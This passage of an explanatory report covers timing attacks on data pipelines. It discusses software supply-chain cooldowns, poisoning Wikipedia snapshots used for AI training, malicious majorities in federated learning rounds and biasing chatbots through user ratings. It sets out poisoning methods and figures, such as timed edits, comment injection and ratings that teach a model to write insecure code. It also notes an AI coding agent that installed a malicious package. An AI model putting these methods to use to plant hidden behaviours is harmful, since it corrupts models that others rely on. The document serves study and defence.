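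| Attack | Time from release to removal or discovery | Would seven days have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes |
| Axios | 2 hours 53 minutes | Yes |
| Telnyx | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes |
| s1ngularity | About 4 hours | Yes |
| XZ Utils | 33 days | No |

Datadog Security Labs points out that even a 12-hour cooldown on new releases would have blocked the Axios and s1ngularity attacks. The XZ backdoor would have outlasted the fixed 21-day wait that the security company Snyk applies to its automatic upgrades. Debian normally holds new packages for two to ten days before they enter its testing version, and the backdoor went unnoticed during that delay.

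Woodruff's figure of eight in ten probably overstates the protection a cooldown gives, because it is based only on known attacks. Attacks that nobody has discovered are the most likely to outlast a cooldown.

### Who uses cooldowns

Package managers, the programs developers use to install components, adopted cooldowns quickly. The JavaScript package managers pnpm, Yarn, Bun and npm all added them between September 2025 and February 2026. The main Python installers now have them, and Ruby's Bundler followed in June 2026. Developers of the tools for Go and PHP are still discussing the idea.

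npm's version was therefore available before the Axios attack, but developers had to turn it on. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 of them, about 9%, had used its cooldown feature by the end of April 2026, ten months after GitHub introduced it. Adoption grew fastest in March and April, and some of that growth may have been a response to the Axios attack.

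A warning from a program that checks projects for security problems prompted 43 of the 92 cooldown adoptions with a known reason. Among the settings that specified a general delay, 64% used seven days. GitHub has since given Dependabot a three-day cooldown by default, which will probably protect more projects than a longer one that each project must set up. The default exempts security fixes, since delaying those would leave users exposed to known flaws.

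A cooldown set in one tool does not cover software installed in other ways. A developer can bypass a project's setting by installing a package by hand. GitGuardian helped investigate a case where an AI coding agent updated an experimental project's components and installed the malicious version of LiteLLM. GitGuardian recommends setting a cooldown in every package manager on a computer, including unused ones, because an agent may use a tool its owner has not secured.

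### Someone has to install first

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that cooldowns rely on other people getting hacked. Users who wait are safe because others install the malicious release first, notice the damage and report it. If everyone waited seven days, nobody would make those discoveries in the first week, and all users would be exposed together on the eighth day.

Scanners can sometimes detect malicious code before it harms anyone, so the objection is not decisive. Socket's scanner flagged the package behind the Axios attack before any Axios user had installed it. This is good evidence, although Socket sells the scanner and had a reason to publicize its success. Kurmi, whose company StepSecurity also sells security tools, reports that one of those tools detected Axios making a suspicious connection during a routine automated test of another project. The test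 ran in an isolated environment, so an early installation need not harm anyone.

Real users still do some of this work. They sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the malicious release. People and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times before PyPI blocked them. The XZ backdoor went undetected for over a month until Freund found it. If everyone had waited two months to install that version, the discovery might well have come later too.

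Attackers can also adapt to cooldowns. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025) argues that past attackers expected their targets to update quickly. If most users wait a week, an attacker can write code that does nothing suspicious for two. Datadog Security Labs also expects this, and notes that code that doesn't run during installation takes longer to discover. Scanners can still examine dormant code during the wait, so cooldowns keep some value, but they will probably be less effective once most people use them than they appeared in 2025 and 2026.

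The free-rider article proposes that registries hold every new release in an "upload queue" before making it available. During the wait, the registry could scan the release, show everyone what had changed and notify all the project's maintainers. DigitalBrainJS might then have learned of the false Axios release before any user received it. A queue would also protect people who never change their settings. Releases would still need early testers, but these could be volunteers instead of unsuspecting users. gem.coop, a small community-run server for Ruby packages, already offers a version of this with a 48-hour delay.

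Another defense is to require two maintainers to approve each release of a heavily used package. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter about JavaScript development, argues that this would have stopped the Axios attack, but acknowledges that it would be difficult for projects with only one maintainer. By 2024, XZ had two maintainers, Collin and Tan. The rule would have required Collin to check every release Tan prepared, but Collin had brought Tan in because he could not keep up with the work.

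## Wikipedia: bad edits timed to reach AI training data

Almost anyone can edit a Wikipedia article, and most edits appear immediately. Other editors check them afterward and undo the bad ones. Quick corrections protect most readers, but developers often train language models on saved copies of Wikipedia. If Wikipedia saves a copy while a bad edit is in place, the edit stays in that copy even after editors fix the live article.

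### The ClueBot NG outages

ClueBot NG is a program that finds and reverts vandalism on the English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2011 it went down four times, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) used these outages as a natural experiment to find out how fast the site deals with bad edits without the bot.

The median time to revert almost doubled while ClueBot NG was down, according to The Signpost's *Recent research* (2013), a review in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. Bots normally made the vast majority of their reverts within a minute of the edit, and no other tool did this early work during the outage. Editors at first reverted a smaller share of edits than usual, but they got to the rest later.

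The outages did not happen on randomly chosen dates, but there were four of them, so one unusual week is unlikely to explain the result. However, the figures are old and may not describe Wikipedia's current tools.

More recent work suggests that bots help less with harder problems. In *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems*, Mindel, Aaltonen and colleagues examined 4,473 quality problems in Wikipedia articles. Problems disappeared sooner when more people were editing the article, whether or not they had edited it before. The number of bots made no difference by itself.

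The two findings are compatible because Mindel and colleagues began timing after someone had already detected a problem, whereas ClueBot NG saves time mainly by detecting vandalism. A bot can remove an obvious insult in seconds, but rewriting a misleading paragraph probably takes a person. Honest participation may therefore matter more for correcting plausible false claims than for removing crude vandalism. The evidence for this is only a correlation, and articles that attract many editors may also have problems that are easier to fix.

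### Why a later correction may not help

Wikipedia forbids programs from collecting articles in bulk from its live site. Instead, it publishes regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which developers use to build training sets. If an editor reverts vandalism ten minutes after a snapshot, people who read the live article see the corrected text, but anyone who downloads that snapshot, even years later, still gets the vandalized version.

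In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could exploit this gap. They collected the edits made to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reverts by the words editors commonly use to label them. The table gives their approximate results for edits that were eventually reverted.

| Time since the edit | Already reverted | Still in place |
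|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 35% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 32% |
| 1 day | 90% | 10% |

A bad edit made a day before Wikipedia copies the article for a snapshot has about a 10% chance of ending up in the snapshot. The chance is 32% for an edit made an hour before and 50% for one made five minutes before. Snapshots came out twice a month at the time, so someone who vandalized articles at random moments would usually be more than a day early.

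The table leaves out bad edits that nobody noticed. Attackers need good timing mainly when editors catch bad edits quickly. A false date in an obscure biography may last for years and appear in every snapshot, so an attacker who can write convincing falsehoods has little reason to time them.

### How the researchers arrived at 6.5%

Carlini and colleagues worked only from public records and made no edits to Wikipedia. Planting false edits and timing their removal would have been more accurate, but they considered it unethical.

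A timed edit can fail in two ways. It can come too late, after the snapshot program has copied the article, or too early, so that editors revert it before the program gets there. The attacker has to pick a moment that balances these risks. The researchers found that they could predict when the program would reach an article to within about an hour on average. They then calculated

share of edits that reach the snapshot = average over all articles of (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if it is late) × (chance that nobody reverts it before the copy)

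The researchers knew only a range of times when the program could have copied each article. They counted an edit as successful only if it was made before the earliest of those times and would still have been there at the latest. With the best choice of timing, the average success rate was 6.5%. This cautious counting probably explains much of the gap between that figure and the 32% in the table for edits made an hour ahead.

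The paper reports that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. This figure may be easier to understand as the success rate of someone who made one timed edit to every article. That would require millions of edits in about a day, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would stop anything on that scale.

A small attack is more realistic. At the same rate, 1,000 attempts would put about 65 poisoned articles in the snapshot. That may matter, because *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a few hundred poisoned documents can give a model a hidden behavior.

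The researchers also chose the best timing with hindsight, which an attacker could not do, so their estimate may be too high. But they assumed a single attempt per article, which may make it too low, because a determined attacker could put an edit back after someone reverted it. They knew of no real attack that had poisoned a large web dataset by any method.

### Smaller editions and predictable snapshots

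The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. The share of articles an attacker could have poisoned ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were more exposed than the English one.

According to Carlini and colleagues, smaller editions are more exposed mainly because their snapshots are more predictable, rather than because they have fewer editors to catch bad edits. Copying a small edition takes less time, so the moment at which the program reaches a given article varies less. A small edition also changes less between snapshots, which keeps the copying speed steady. The attacker benefits from knowing the cut-off more precisely, even if *h* in the attacker-share formula is no lower than usual.

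The researchers warn that attackers could still choose languages with fewer moderators, but they did not separately measure the effect of having fewer moderators. Copying times were also harder to reconstruct for editions with few edits. For some small editions, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the range of possible times was so wide that the cautious counting rule produced very low figures. A result near 1% may therefore reflect poor measurement more than good protection. None of the researchers actively edited Wikipedia in any language, so they may also have missed some words editors use to label reverts.

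Bad edits can do more harm in these languages because multilingual training sets tend to depend more on Wikipedia. Google trained the multilingual version of BERT, an early language model, entirely on the 104 largest Wikipedia editions.

### From a snapshot to a model

Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of English training data than it used to. It supplied over 75% of the words used to train the original BERT. It accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). The decline is obvious even though the first figure counts words and the second counts documents. Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages.

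Graf and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker could reach that larger part by posting comments on other people's websites. They simulated comments on stored pages and followed them through the steps that turn web pages into training data. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments placed there, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%.

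A timed Wikipedia edit is about 50 times as likely to reach the snapshot, although the 6.5% figure does not account for later filtering. Comments are a threat because attackers can post them in so many places. If attackers could comment on every page that allows it, they would affect 0.13% of documents, about twice Wikipedia's whole share of Dolma 3. Timing should matter little on websites where nobody removes bad comments, because the text will still be there whenever a crawler arrives.

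Text that reaches the training data may have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data that contained a little text favoring one company over a rival, which biased the models toward that company. After further training on ordinary conversations, the smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million weights kept under 15%. It is uncertain whether this trend continues in commercial models, which are far larger, and a hidden response to a rare phrase may behave differently from a general bias.

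### Random order and a waiting period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two defenses for Wikipedia's snapshots. The simpler one is to copy the articles in random order. The English snapshot already took nearly a day, so an attacker who did not know the order would have to keep a bad edit in place for most of that time to be sure it was copied. The researchers put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. An edit that lasted that long would be present for only about a tenth of a 24-hour snapshot, so they conclude that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles.

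This is probably optimistic, because correction times vary so much. By the researchers' figures, about a tenth of bad edits last longer than a day and would reach the snapshot regardless of the order. Others last for many hours and would have a good chance of reaching it. The calculation also assumes that the attacker does not use other accounts to restore reverted edits.

The more thorough defense is a waiting period. Wikipedia would copy each article, hold the copy for a day, apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime, and then release the snapshot. A five-minute wait would have given editors time to revert 50% of the bad edits, and a one-day wait 90%. Wikipedia would apply only trusted moderators' corrections because attackers could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text from the copy.

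A held snapshot resembles a release cooldown for software but avoids the free-rider problem. Wikipedia's readers and editors see the live article, so they can find the errors even if every developer waits to train on a snapshot.

Neither defense stops an edit that editors don't recognize as bad. An attacker could choose rarely visited articles, where correction takes longer than a day. Carlini and colleagues also mention slow, subtle changes that look acceptable to a human reviewer but affect what a model learns.

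### What has changed since 2023

Before publishing, the researchers reported the problem to Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, and its staff acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since changed its snapshots considerably, apparently for other reasons.

In January 2026 Wikimedia reduced its snapshots from two a month to one and began to publish files from a new system. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a page from the organization's public task tracker, recommends the new files because they are more stable. Monthly snapshots give an attacker half as many cut-offs to aim at. But each snapshot remains the newest for about twice as long, so more people could download a successful edit.

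The new system works from a continuous record of page changes. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I*, an early plan for it, aimed to publish files with a delay of at most two days. This delay would protect training data only if corrections made in that time replaced the bad text, which the plan does not provide for. The January announcement does not mention a waiting period or a random order.

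The 2023 estimates may not apply to the new files, which could be harder or easier to target than the old ones. Nobody appears to have repeated the study on the new files. Wikimedia still produces the older system's main file of articles, which many programs use, so the original weakness may persist there.

The new files come with SHA-256 checksums, as Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) records. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it lets people detect whether the file has changed since publication. It does not protect against a bad edit that was in the article when Wikimedia made the file, because the checksum is calculated from a file that already contains the edit.

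Checksums are more useful against the other attack in Carlini and colleagues' paper. Many image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. An attacker can buy an expired domain that a dataset links to and replace its images. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in the popular LAION-400M dataset. This attack needs no precise timing, because the new owner controls the site for as long as the registration lasts.

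Six datasets added checksums after the researchers contacted them, and the most widely used download program added an option to verify them. Three datasets that appeared after the paper's first release had no checksums. This may be partly because checksums also rule out images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In one 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly.

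Developers who use Wikipedia's text can now also avoid the public schedule. Wikimedia Enterprise, the organization's commercial service, offers a live stream of every change, which developers can use to keep an existing collection up to date. They receive reverts as well as bad edits, and outsiders don't know when they will save a copy for training. That copy will still include any bad edits that happen to be in place when it is saved.

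Developers could add a waiting period without any action by Wikimedia. The new exports include articles' past versions, so a developer could take each article as it stood a day before the export ended and leave out any edit that editors reverted during that last day. This would take more computing than using the latest text and make the training data a day older.

### Croatian Wikipedia

A waiting period works only if editors can correct bad text. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of administrators (editors with extra powers, such as blocking other users) prevented this. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024) describes how the group controlled the edition from at least 2011 until 2020 and introduced far-right bias and disinformation. When other editors objected, the group reverted their edits and blocked or banned them.

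One example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by Croatia's fascist Ustasha regime during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. From 2017 to 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave the low death counts of known Holocaust deniers the same weight as the work of historians.

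The group did not need to time its edits, because any snapshot from those years would have contained its version. Holding the snapshot for a day would not have helped and could have made matters worse. The administrators were the people whose corrections Wikipedia would normally trust, and they could have used the delay to remove accurate edits from the copy.

A shortage of editors does not explain the takeover well. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian are closely related languages with their own editions, and they also share a combined Serbo-Croatian edition. Since 2016, the Croatian edition has averaged 181 active editors a month, compared with 318 for the Serbian, 44 for the Bosnian and 40 for the Serbo-Croatian. Yet the two smallest editions seem to have largely escaped capture. But these averages begin five years after the takeover, so the Croatian figure may be low partly because the group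 had driven editors away.

Kharazian and colleagues interviewed people involved in these editions and in Wikipedia more widely, and conclude that three conditions together made the takeover possible. The Croatian edition was an attractive target, its early administration was not very open, and its members preferred informal, personal leadership to formal rules. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of four editions cannot show how much each condition mattered.

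The attacker-share formula is a poor guide here because it counts contributions, and an administrator's power to block people has much more effect than an extra edit. The administrators also lowered *h* by removing the people who would have corrected them, which created a quiet period that they could prolong.

Wikipedia editors openly discussed the problem with the Croatian edition, and in 2018 the news site Balkan Insight reported on how the edition played down Ustasha crimes. By 2020 many of its administrators had lost their positions, and Wikipedia had banned the worst offenders. Kharazian and colleagues credit this correction largely to volunteer editors, but ordinary editing within the edition had failed to fix the problem for about ten years.

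A developer could have noticed the Jasenovac article by comparing it with the same article in other languages. Such comparisons can flag suspicious text, but they do not show which version is right, and they would be a poor reason to discard a whole language edition. Kharazian and colleagues cite a study by Rogers of articles on the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. In that study, the Croatian and Bosnian versions called the killings genocide, and an early Serbian version played them down.

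## Federated learning: training rounds with few honest devices

Federated learning can have a new cut-off every few minutes, whereas Wikipedia publishes a snapshot once a month. A server trains one model using many devices, often phones, while the owners' data stays on the devices. In each round, the server sends the current model to some of the available devices. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data and returns an update, a list of proposed changes to the weights. The server combines the updates into a single change, applies it and starts the next round.

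Google has trained parts of its phone keyboard, Gboard, with federated learning. A next-word prediction model took 3,000 rounds of two to three minutes each, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). The share of attackers varies from round to round, so a round can have a malicious majority by chance or because of its timing, even if 90% of all devices are honest.

### Robust aggregation

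The simplest way to combine updates is to average them, but then one device can ruin the result. Suppose four honest devices propose raising a weight by 2, 3, 3 and 4, and an attacker proposes lowering it by 100. Averaging these changes lowers the weight by 17.6.

Robust aggregation rules limit the effect of such an outlier. The median takes the middle proposal for each weight, which is 3 here. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest proposals and averages the rest, which gives 2.67 if one is dropped at each end. A third rule, Krum, compares whole updates and picks the one most similar to the others.

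All three rules assume a limit on the number of malicious devices in the round. As with star ratings, the median protects only while attackers are a minority. A trimmed mean fails when there are more attackers than it trims. The usual guarantee for Krum requires at least 2*f* + 3 devices in a round with *f* malicious ones, so a round of ten can tolerate at most three malicious devices.

### Unsafe rounds by chance

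Maric and Abbas analyze how often a round breaks these limits when the malicious devices do nothing special. If a fraction *q* of a large population is malicious and *k* devices take part at random, the chance that at least *m* of them are malicious is

P = sum, for *i* from *m* to *k*, of C(*k*, *i*) × *q*^*i* × (1 − *q*)^(*k* − *i*)

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* devices from *k*. The chance of at least one such round in *W* independent rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^*W*.

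If 10% of devices are malicious, a round of ten devices has a 0.16% chance of being at least half malicious. Over 1,000 rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about 80%. With 20 devices in each round, the chance over 1,000 rounds is under 1%.

Maric and Abbas also simulated 200 devices, 15% of them malicious, and counted a round as unsafe if about a third or more of its devices were malicious. When an average of four devices took part, over 21% of rounds were unsafe. Smaller rounds are not always worse by this measure: a round of one device is unsafe 15% of the time and a round of three 39% of the time, because a single malicious device makes either round unsafe.

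The rule's guarantee does not apply in an unsafe round, but the model is not necessarily damaged. In a second simulation, the malicious devices sent reversed updates and the server used the median. After 300 rounds, the model's error was below 0.001 with about 60 devices per round, but it stalled near 0.01 with about six. The error is the distance from known correct values in a simple simulated task, so these figures are a poor guide to how much such an attack would harm a real phone model.

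Skipping every round with fewer than eight devices removed the sudden errors but slowed training, because most rounds were that small. Holding updates until eight had accumulated also removed the errors and restored most of the speed.

### How large a round must be

Eight devices would be too few for most purposes. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derived a round size that keeps the attackers in the minority throughout training with a chosen probability *p*. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for devices that may send anything, because of a fault or on purpose.) For *T* rounds, the size is

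ln(4*T* / (1 − *p*)) / *D*, rounded up, plus 2, where *D* = ½ ln(1 / (4*q*(1 − *q*)))

*D* shrinks toward zero as the malicious fraction *q* approaches one half, so the required size grows without limit. The table applies the formula with *p* set to 99%.

| Malicious devices | Devices needed per round, 500 rounds | Devices needed per round, 50,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 | 35 |
| 20% | 57 | 78 |
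| 30% | 143 | 195 |
| 40% | 601 | 826 |

Training for a hundred times as many rounds requires only about a third more devices per round. The fraction of malicious devices matters much more, so an attacker gains a lot by raising it at the right moment.

The formula's minimum number of devices per round is conservative. Allouah and colleagues trained an image model on 150 simulated devices, 30 of them malicious. The formula gives a minimum of 57 per round, but training failed only when fewer than 30 took part.

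### Attackers who choose their rounds

So far, malicious and honest devices have been equally likely to take part. Maric and Abbas also give a formula for the case in which they are not. If *f* of *N* devices are malicious, and malicious and honest devices take part with probabilities p_B and p_H, the expected malicious share is

*f* × p_B / (*f* × p_B + (*N* − *f*) × p_H)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 devices are malicious and always available, while each honest device is available a tenth of the time. About 90 honest devices are then available at any moment, so malicious devices make up about 53% of those available.

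A minimum round size does not solve this problem. A larger random sample brings the attackers' share of each round closer to 53%, which makes a malicious majority more likely. The attackers' devices also count toward the minimum, much as Humpy's votes counted toward Compound's quorum.

An attacker who controls the server can exclude honest devices instead of waiting for them to leave. *DIST-FL* (2026) describes how such an attacker could exclude chosen devices round after round, for example the 25 out of 75 that hold pictures of trucks.

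### Day and night on phones

Phones in Google's system train only while idle, charging and on an unmetered network, usually Wi-Fi, so participation peaks at night and is lowest during the day, the opposite of most websites. For a mostly American population, *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports four times as many participating devices at the peak as at the low point. *Resource-Efficient Federated Learning* (2021) found the same nightly peak in a week of records from 136,000 phone users. Most devices were available for less than ten minutes at a time, so a malicious phone that stays plugged in all day would have a considerable advantage.

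A fourfold cycle is milder than the tenfold gap in the example above. If malicious devices make up 10% of participants at the nightly peak and stay equally active during the day, their share rises to 31% at the low point. The chance that a round of ten devices is at least half malicious rises from 0.16% to about 16%. Allouah and colleagues' formula gives a safe round size for 500 rounds of 155 devices, up from 26.

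*Applied Federated Learning* (Yang, Andrew and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google trained a Gboard model that decides when to show search suggestions. The target was 100 phones per round, and the server would not start a round with fewer than 80. At least 80% of the phones in a round had to report back within two minutes. Around noon, so few rounds met these conditions that training almost stopped. Quiet hours therefore slowed training instead of producing tiny rounds. Even if 31% of phones were malicious, a round of 80 would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being at least half malicious.

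The honest phones available by day were also unusual. Yang and colleagues suggest that many had old batteries and that others were in or around India with their language set to American English. The model's error was higher in the daytime. Honest updates probably vary more when the phones do, which could make robust aggregation harder because its rules treat unusual updates as suspicious. These measurements show that quiet periods exist, but they include no record of an attack during one.

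### Early and late rounds

Later honest rounds can undo much of the damage from a poisoned one. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) simulated 50 devices, with five taking part in each of 200 rounds. Malicious devices mislabeled one kind of image in their own data, for example by calling airplanes birds, and the server took a plain average of the devices' updates. When the attack ended before round 75, the final model was about as accurate as one that was never attacked, although a few runs took longer to recover.

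Attacks that began at round 75 did more lasting harm, and the last round mattered most. When at least one of the five devices in that round was malicious, the final model's success rate on the targeted images averaged 12 percentage points lower in one dataset and 24 points lower in the other than when all five were honest.

The researchers also made malicious devices more available than honest ones in the later rounds. When at least 10% of devices were malicious, this could reduce the model's success on the targeted images by more than 20%. Five malicious devices were enough to fill every place in a round. With fewer than five, the extra availability made little difference.

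Tolpegin and colleagues pointed out that Gboard's charging rule would let attackers take part when honest phones could not. Their results suggest that the damage from a daytime attack would mostly wear off during the next night's training, unless the developer took the final model before then. Google also tested finished models on live users before adopting them, which should reveal a general loss of quality but might miss a small, targeted change. The experiment probably overstates the danger for Gboard, because its rounds had only five devices and a single malicious one made up 20% of a round.

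### Surviving a malicious majority

A server can use contributions from earlier rounds instead of preventing rounds with a malicious majority. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2026) describes a server that stores the latest contribution from every device. In each round, the server applies a robust rule to the new and stored contributions together, giving an old contribution less weight the longer its device has been away. If five of 25 devices are malicious, they supply five of the 25 contributions in every round, even when no honest device is present.

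The experiment used 25 devices, 20% of them malicious. Each device had a 10% chance of taking part in a round, so rounds averaged 2.5 devices. Two standard methods collapsed during the first pass through the training data, even with a robust aggregation rule. The new method kept learning and reached the best accuracy in most settings, although it performed poorly with some aggregation rules.

The method's guarantee assumes that every device is equally likely to take part. If attackers stayed online through a long quiet period, old stored contributions would still outnumber theirs, but would carry less and less weight. Otsuka and colleagues say that attacks designed to exploit the stored contributions are a topic for future work.

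The approach also requires the same devices to take part repeatedly. About 1.5 million users contributed to Gboard's next-word model over 3,000 rounds, or 500 users for each round, so a typical phone probably took part only once or twice. The method is better suited to a small, stable group of machines.

In *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), the server keeps a small test set of its own. It gives more weight to updates that reduce the model's error on this set and ignores those that increase it. In principle, this works with a single honest device in the round. But the test data must resemble the data on the devices, and such data may be hard to get when federated learning is used to protect privacy. Google's developers, for example, never had access to the data behind the search-suggestion model.

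Privacy protections also interfere with other defenses. Maric and Abbas suggest limiting the influence of devices that take part much more often than honest ones normally do. In the system that Yang and colleagues describe, phones did not identify themselves, so the server could not have tracked how often each one took part or stored a contribution for each phone. Google's system can also use secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of a group's updates, so the server cannot take a median across the phones in that group.

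### How many devices could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that most of this research assumes impossibly strong attackers. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 100 million phones to control 10% of them. They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% for attackers who only feed bad data to phones, and 0.01% for attackers who break into phones and alter the updates directly. Even 0.01% of Gboard's installations is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million to buy at the paper's price of about $25 each, not counting any work to keep them running undetected.

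At these fractions, attacks reduced the accuracy of models trained with robust rules by at most one percentage point. Norm-bounding, a defense that scales down any update above a set size, needs very little computation and worked as well as the elaborate rules.

Plain averaging did less well, losing about 4, 9 and 10 points on the three datasets when 0.01% of devices sent altered updates, according to the paper's introduction. A later passage puts the 10-point loss at about 2 points. The researchers call plain averaging "highly robust" in practice, which seems generous if the larger figures are right. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, so they knew how real systems operate but also had an interest in the conclusion.

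Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the number of devices per round, with 1% of devices malicious. The number had no noticeable effect when the server used a robust rule for combining updates. With plain averaging, altered updates did more damage in larger rounds, because a single altered update can stop the model from learning and a larger round is more likely to include one.

These results do not contradict Maric and Abbas's formulas. With 1% of devices malicious, the chance of a malicious majority in a round of 25 is far below one in a trillion, so such rounds would never have appeared in the experiments. Attacking when few honest devices are present also gains little if malicious devices are rare enough. If 0.1% of devices are malicious and always present, while honest ones are present a tenth of the time, about 1% of the devices present are malicious. In most of the tests, robust rules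 lost less than one point at that level.

The two sides differ mainly in what they assume about the attacker. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that honest and malicious devices drop out at the same rate, which rules out selective participation. They also assume that the operator keeps out fake devices. *XFED* (2026) objects that an attacker could compromise a significant proportion of devices by infecting genuine phones with malware, but the past malware attacks it cites do not show how large that proportion would be in federated learning.

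The share of devices that a group of phones represents also depends on the size of the population. The same 100,000 phones are 0.01% of a billion installations but 1% of the about 10 million devices that Google's system used each day in 2019. They would be 10% of the devices for a model trained on one million phones that use a less common language.

The number of devices an attacker needs also depends on the goal. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) calculates that an attacker must control 71 of 100 devices to have a 99% chance of placing at least four in a round of ten. This supports skeptics of such attacks if an attack has to succeed in every round. But with 20 malicious devices out of 100, about one round in nine would contain four or more, which may be enough for an attacker who needs only one bad round shortly before the model is final.

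Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy. Their results don't show how many devices an attacker would need to train a model to give a false answer to one question, or a hidden response to a rare phrase.

For ordinary phone models with hundreds of devices per round and a robust rule, the skeptics have the better evidence. Quiet periods are more worrying in the satellite networks that Maric and Abbas have in mind. Thirty compromised machines would be 15% of a network of 200, and because orbits are predictable, an attacker could work out in advance when few honest machines will be in contact. Banks or hospitals that train a model together have even fewer participants, but normally all of them take part in every round, so an attacker can't wait for a quiet one.

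## Ratings of chatbot answers: how much one user can change a model

In federated learning, an attacker who takes over a phone can send the server any update. A chatbot user has much less control, because they write the question but can only rate the model's answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such ratings are enough to make a model give false answers to other people.

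### Two hundred ratings

Users can reward a false statement only after the model has written it. The researchers therefore asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rated the false one up and the true one down. In one test, the false statement described an invented animal called a "wag". GPT-5 produced the false statement 43% of the time, and two smaller models produced it 47% and 68% of the time. At those rates, one person could collect 200 false answers in a day or two, using roughly 300 to 470 prompts.

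In the main experiments, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion weights on a mix of 200 poisoned examples and 1,800 ordinary ones from a public dataset. They then asked it about the target topic without the instruction to choose at random. For comparison, they also put false answers directly into the training data, which only someone with privileged access could do.

| Attack | Model picks the false option out of two | Model gives the false or insecure answer to an open question |
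|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | 97% | 93% |
| Ratings only, invented animal | 51% or 65%, up from 5% | Little or no effect |
| Ratings only, fake financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Little or no effect |
| Ratings only, insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The 65% figure comes from a version in which the attacker added the target question to the prompt. A model that guesses between two options is right half the time, so 51% means the model had lost its preference for the true statement, but doesn't show that it had adopted the false one. The results for open questions are closer to ordinary use, and most were weak. Even when the researchers poisoned half of 10,000 examples, the false statement appeared in only 16% of open answers.

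Insecure code was the exception. After training, 60% of the model's programs skipped a check that a website is genuine. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model toward something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. The insecure code is the most worrying result because the programs still work and their users may not notice the missing check.

The results above come from a training method that learns from single ratings. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the model picked the false option 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of open answers. The 11% is far below the first method's 65%, although the paper calls the two methods' results comparable.

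The attack barely affected the model's general ability. The model scored 63.2% on a short test of general knowledge before training, 62.9% after the privileged attack, and around 60% after the ratings-only attack, so a developer who checked only such scores would have missed the change.

### What a 10% share means in practice

An attacker needs one rating for every nine honest ones to make up 10% of all ratings. That is 200 ratings if honest users submit 1,800, but about 111,000 if they submit a million. One user could not plausibly reach that share of a large service's feedback. Reaching it is much more plausible for a new product, a model for a less common language, or a service that trains on a few hours of ratings at a time.

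The 10% figure also understates the attacker's share of the feedback on the target topic. The 1,800 ordinary examples came from a general dataset, so probably none of them concerned wags, and the attacker supplied close to 100% of the feedback on that topic. On a real service, one user might similarly supply nearly all the feedback about a small company or an obscure drug, even at busy times of day.

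When Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 poisoned examples about financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still picked the false option 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. They suggest that ordinary ratings do little to offset the poisoned ones because they concern other subjects. The experiment did not include honest users rating the same false claim down, and a popular topic would have many.

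A developer can also make the attack harder before training. Limiting each account to ten ratings per update would force the attacker to use 20 accounts to submit 200 ratings. Removing near-identical prompts would help too, since the attack repeats a few patterns. The researchers used openly available models and could not test what protections commercial services have.

### The GPT-4o rollback

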